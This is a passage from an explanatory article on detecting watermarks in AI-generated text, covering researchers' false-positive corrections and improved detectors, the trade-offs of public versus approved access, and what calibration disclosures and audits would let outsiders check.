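Dao and colleagues also adopted a correction that needs no access to a company's detector. If the false positive rate averages at most t over all keys, then for any higher rate a,

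share of keys with a rate above a ≤ t / a

To keep the overall risk within 1%, they allow a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate for a good one. The detector's average false positive rate across keys then has to be 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, so it needs much stronger evidence to flag a passage. In their tests, this left no bad keys. Their version of textGrain still detected 99.9% of watermarked passages of 1,000 tokens, though short passages become harder to detect. The correction doesn't work for SynthID's trained detector, which has no guaranteed average false positive rate.

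Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee improved detection in another way. They proved that adding up the words' scores, as OpenAI's detector does, is not the most efficient way to find textGrain's watermark in edited text, and they designed a detector that combines the same scores differently. As a passage gets longer, the new detector's chance of missing the watermark falls as fast as any detector's can. The proof concerns very long texts, so the gain on a 500-word essay may be small.

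Both teams worked from OpenAI's technical report. In 2023, by contrast, anyone could use the classifier, but OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders who complained about it could not repair it. Publishing the method did more to help outsiders make improvements than letting the public use the classifier had, although neither team's work helps an accused writer until OpenAI adopts it.

### What public access costs

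A public detector can also help people evade detection. Public access does little to help measure the tool's accuracy, since rate limits rule out large tests. Approved researchers can run those tests without the same risk. Publishing error rates and settings is also safer than public access. Nemecek and colleagues argue that disclosing a watermark's settings would not make the watermark easier to remove.

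Releasing a tool does less harm if people can already evade it easily. A developer might then reasonably accept that harm so that accused people can check the evidence against them. The hope that public feedback will improve the tool is a weaker reason to release it, given how little OpenAI reported learning from releasing its AI-text classifier in 2023.

### What each form of release lets outsiders check

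| What the developer provides | What outsiders can check | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates only | How much a result should persuade them, if the rates are right | The rates |
| A description of the method, or its code | Whether the method works across many keys and kinds of text | The company's own key and settings |
| A public checker with yes/no answers | Single files and obvious failures | Error rates, if limits on use prevent large tests |
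| Approved access with yes/no answers | The error rate at the company's cut-off, on texts of known origin | How close each text came to the cut-off |
| Approved access with scores | Error rates at other cut-offs, and whether the key favours some kinds of text | How the company chose its key and cut-off |
| Published calibration | Which kinds of text the promised rate covers | Whether the company's account is accurate |
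| An independent audit | How the company creates, assigns and stores its keys | The auditor |

OpenAI tells approved applicants only whether the detector finds a watermark, and they would learn far more from scores. For textGrain, the total score of an unmarked passage of 1,000 tokens should average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. Suppose OpenAI's key gives higher scores to phrases common in contracts, so that unmarked contracts average 1,010. The false positive rate on contracts would then be about 2.2% instead of 1%. A researcher who tested 100 unmarked contracts and got yes/no answers would expect about two flags instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With scores, she would expect to find an average about 10 points too high, though chance alone would rarely move it by more than six.

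Published calibration matters most for a detector like SynthID's trained one, because its cut-off is only as good as the texts used to set it. Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September that no company had disclosed how it calibrated a detector in use. A company could list its calibration texts, with a false positive rate for each kind, without revealing the key. A journalist could then check whether the promised 1% applies to court opinions.

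Companies could provide scores, settings and matched outputs without outside help, but an audit would also need an accredited auditor and an agreed test, and text watermarks still have neither. The AI Act lets the European Commission impose common rules on marking and detection if it finds the voluntary code inadequate, but the Act has not yet produced a test specific enough to run. For now, the best independent evidence of how often OpenAI's detector wrongly flags people comes from researchers who had to build their own copy of it.
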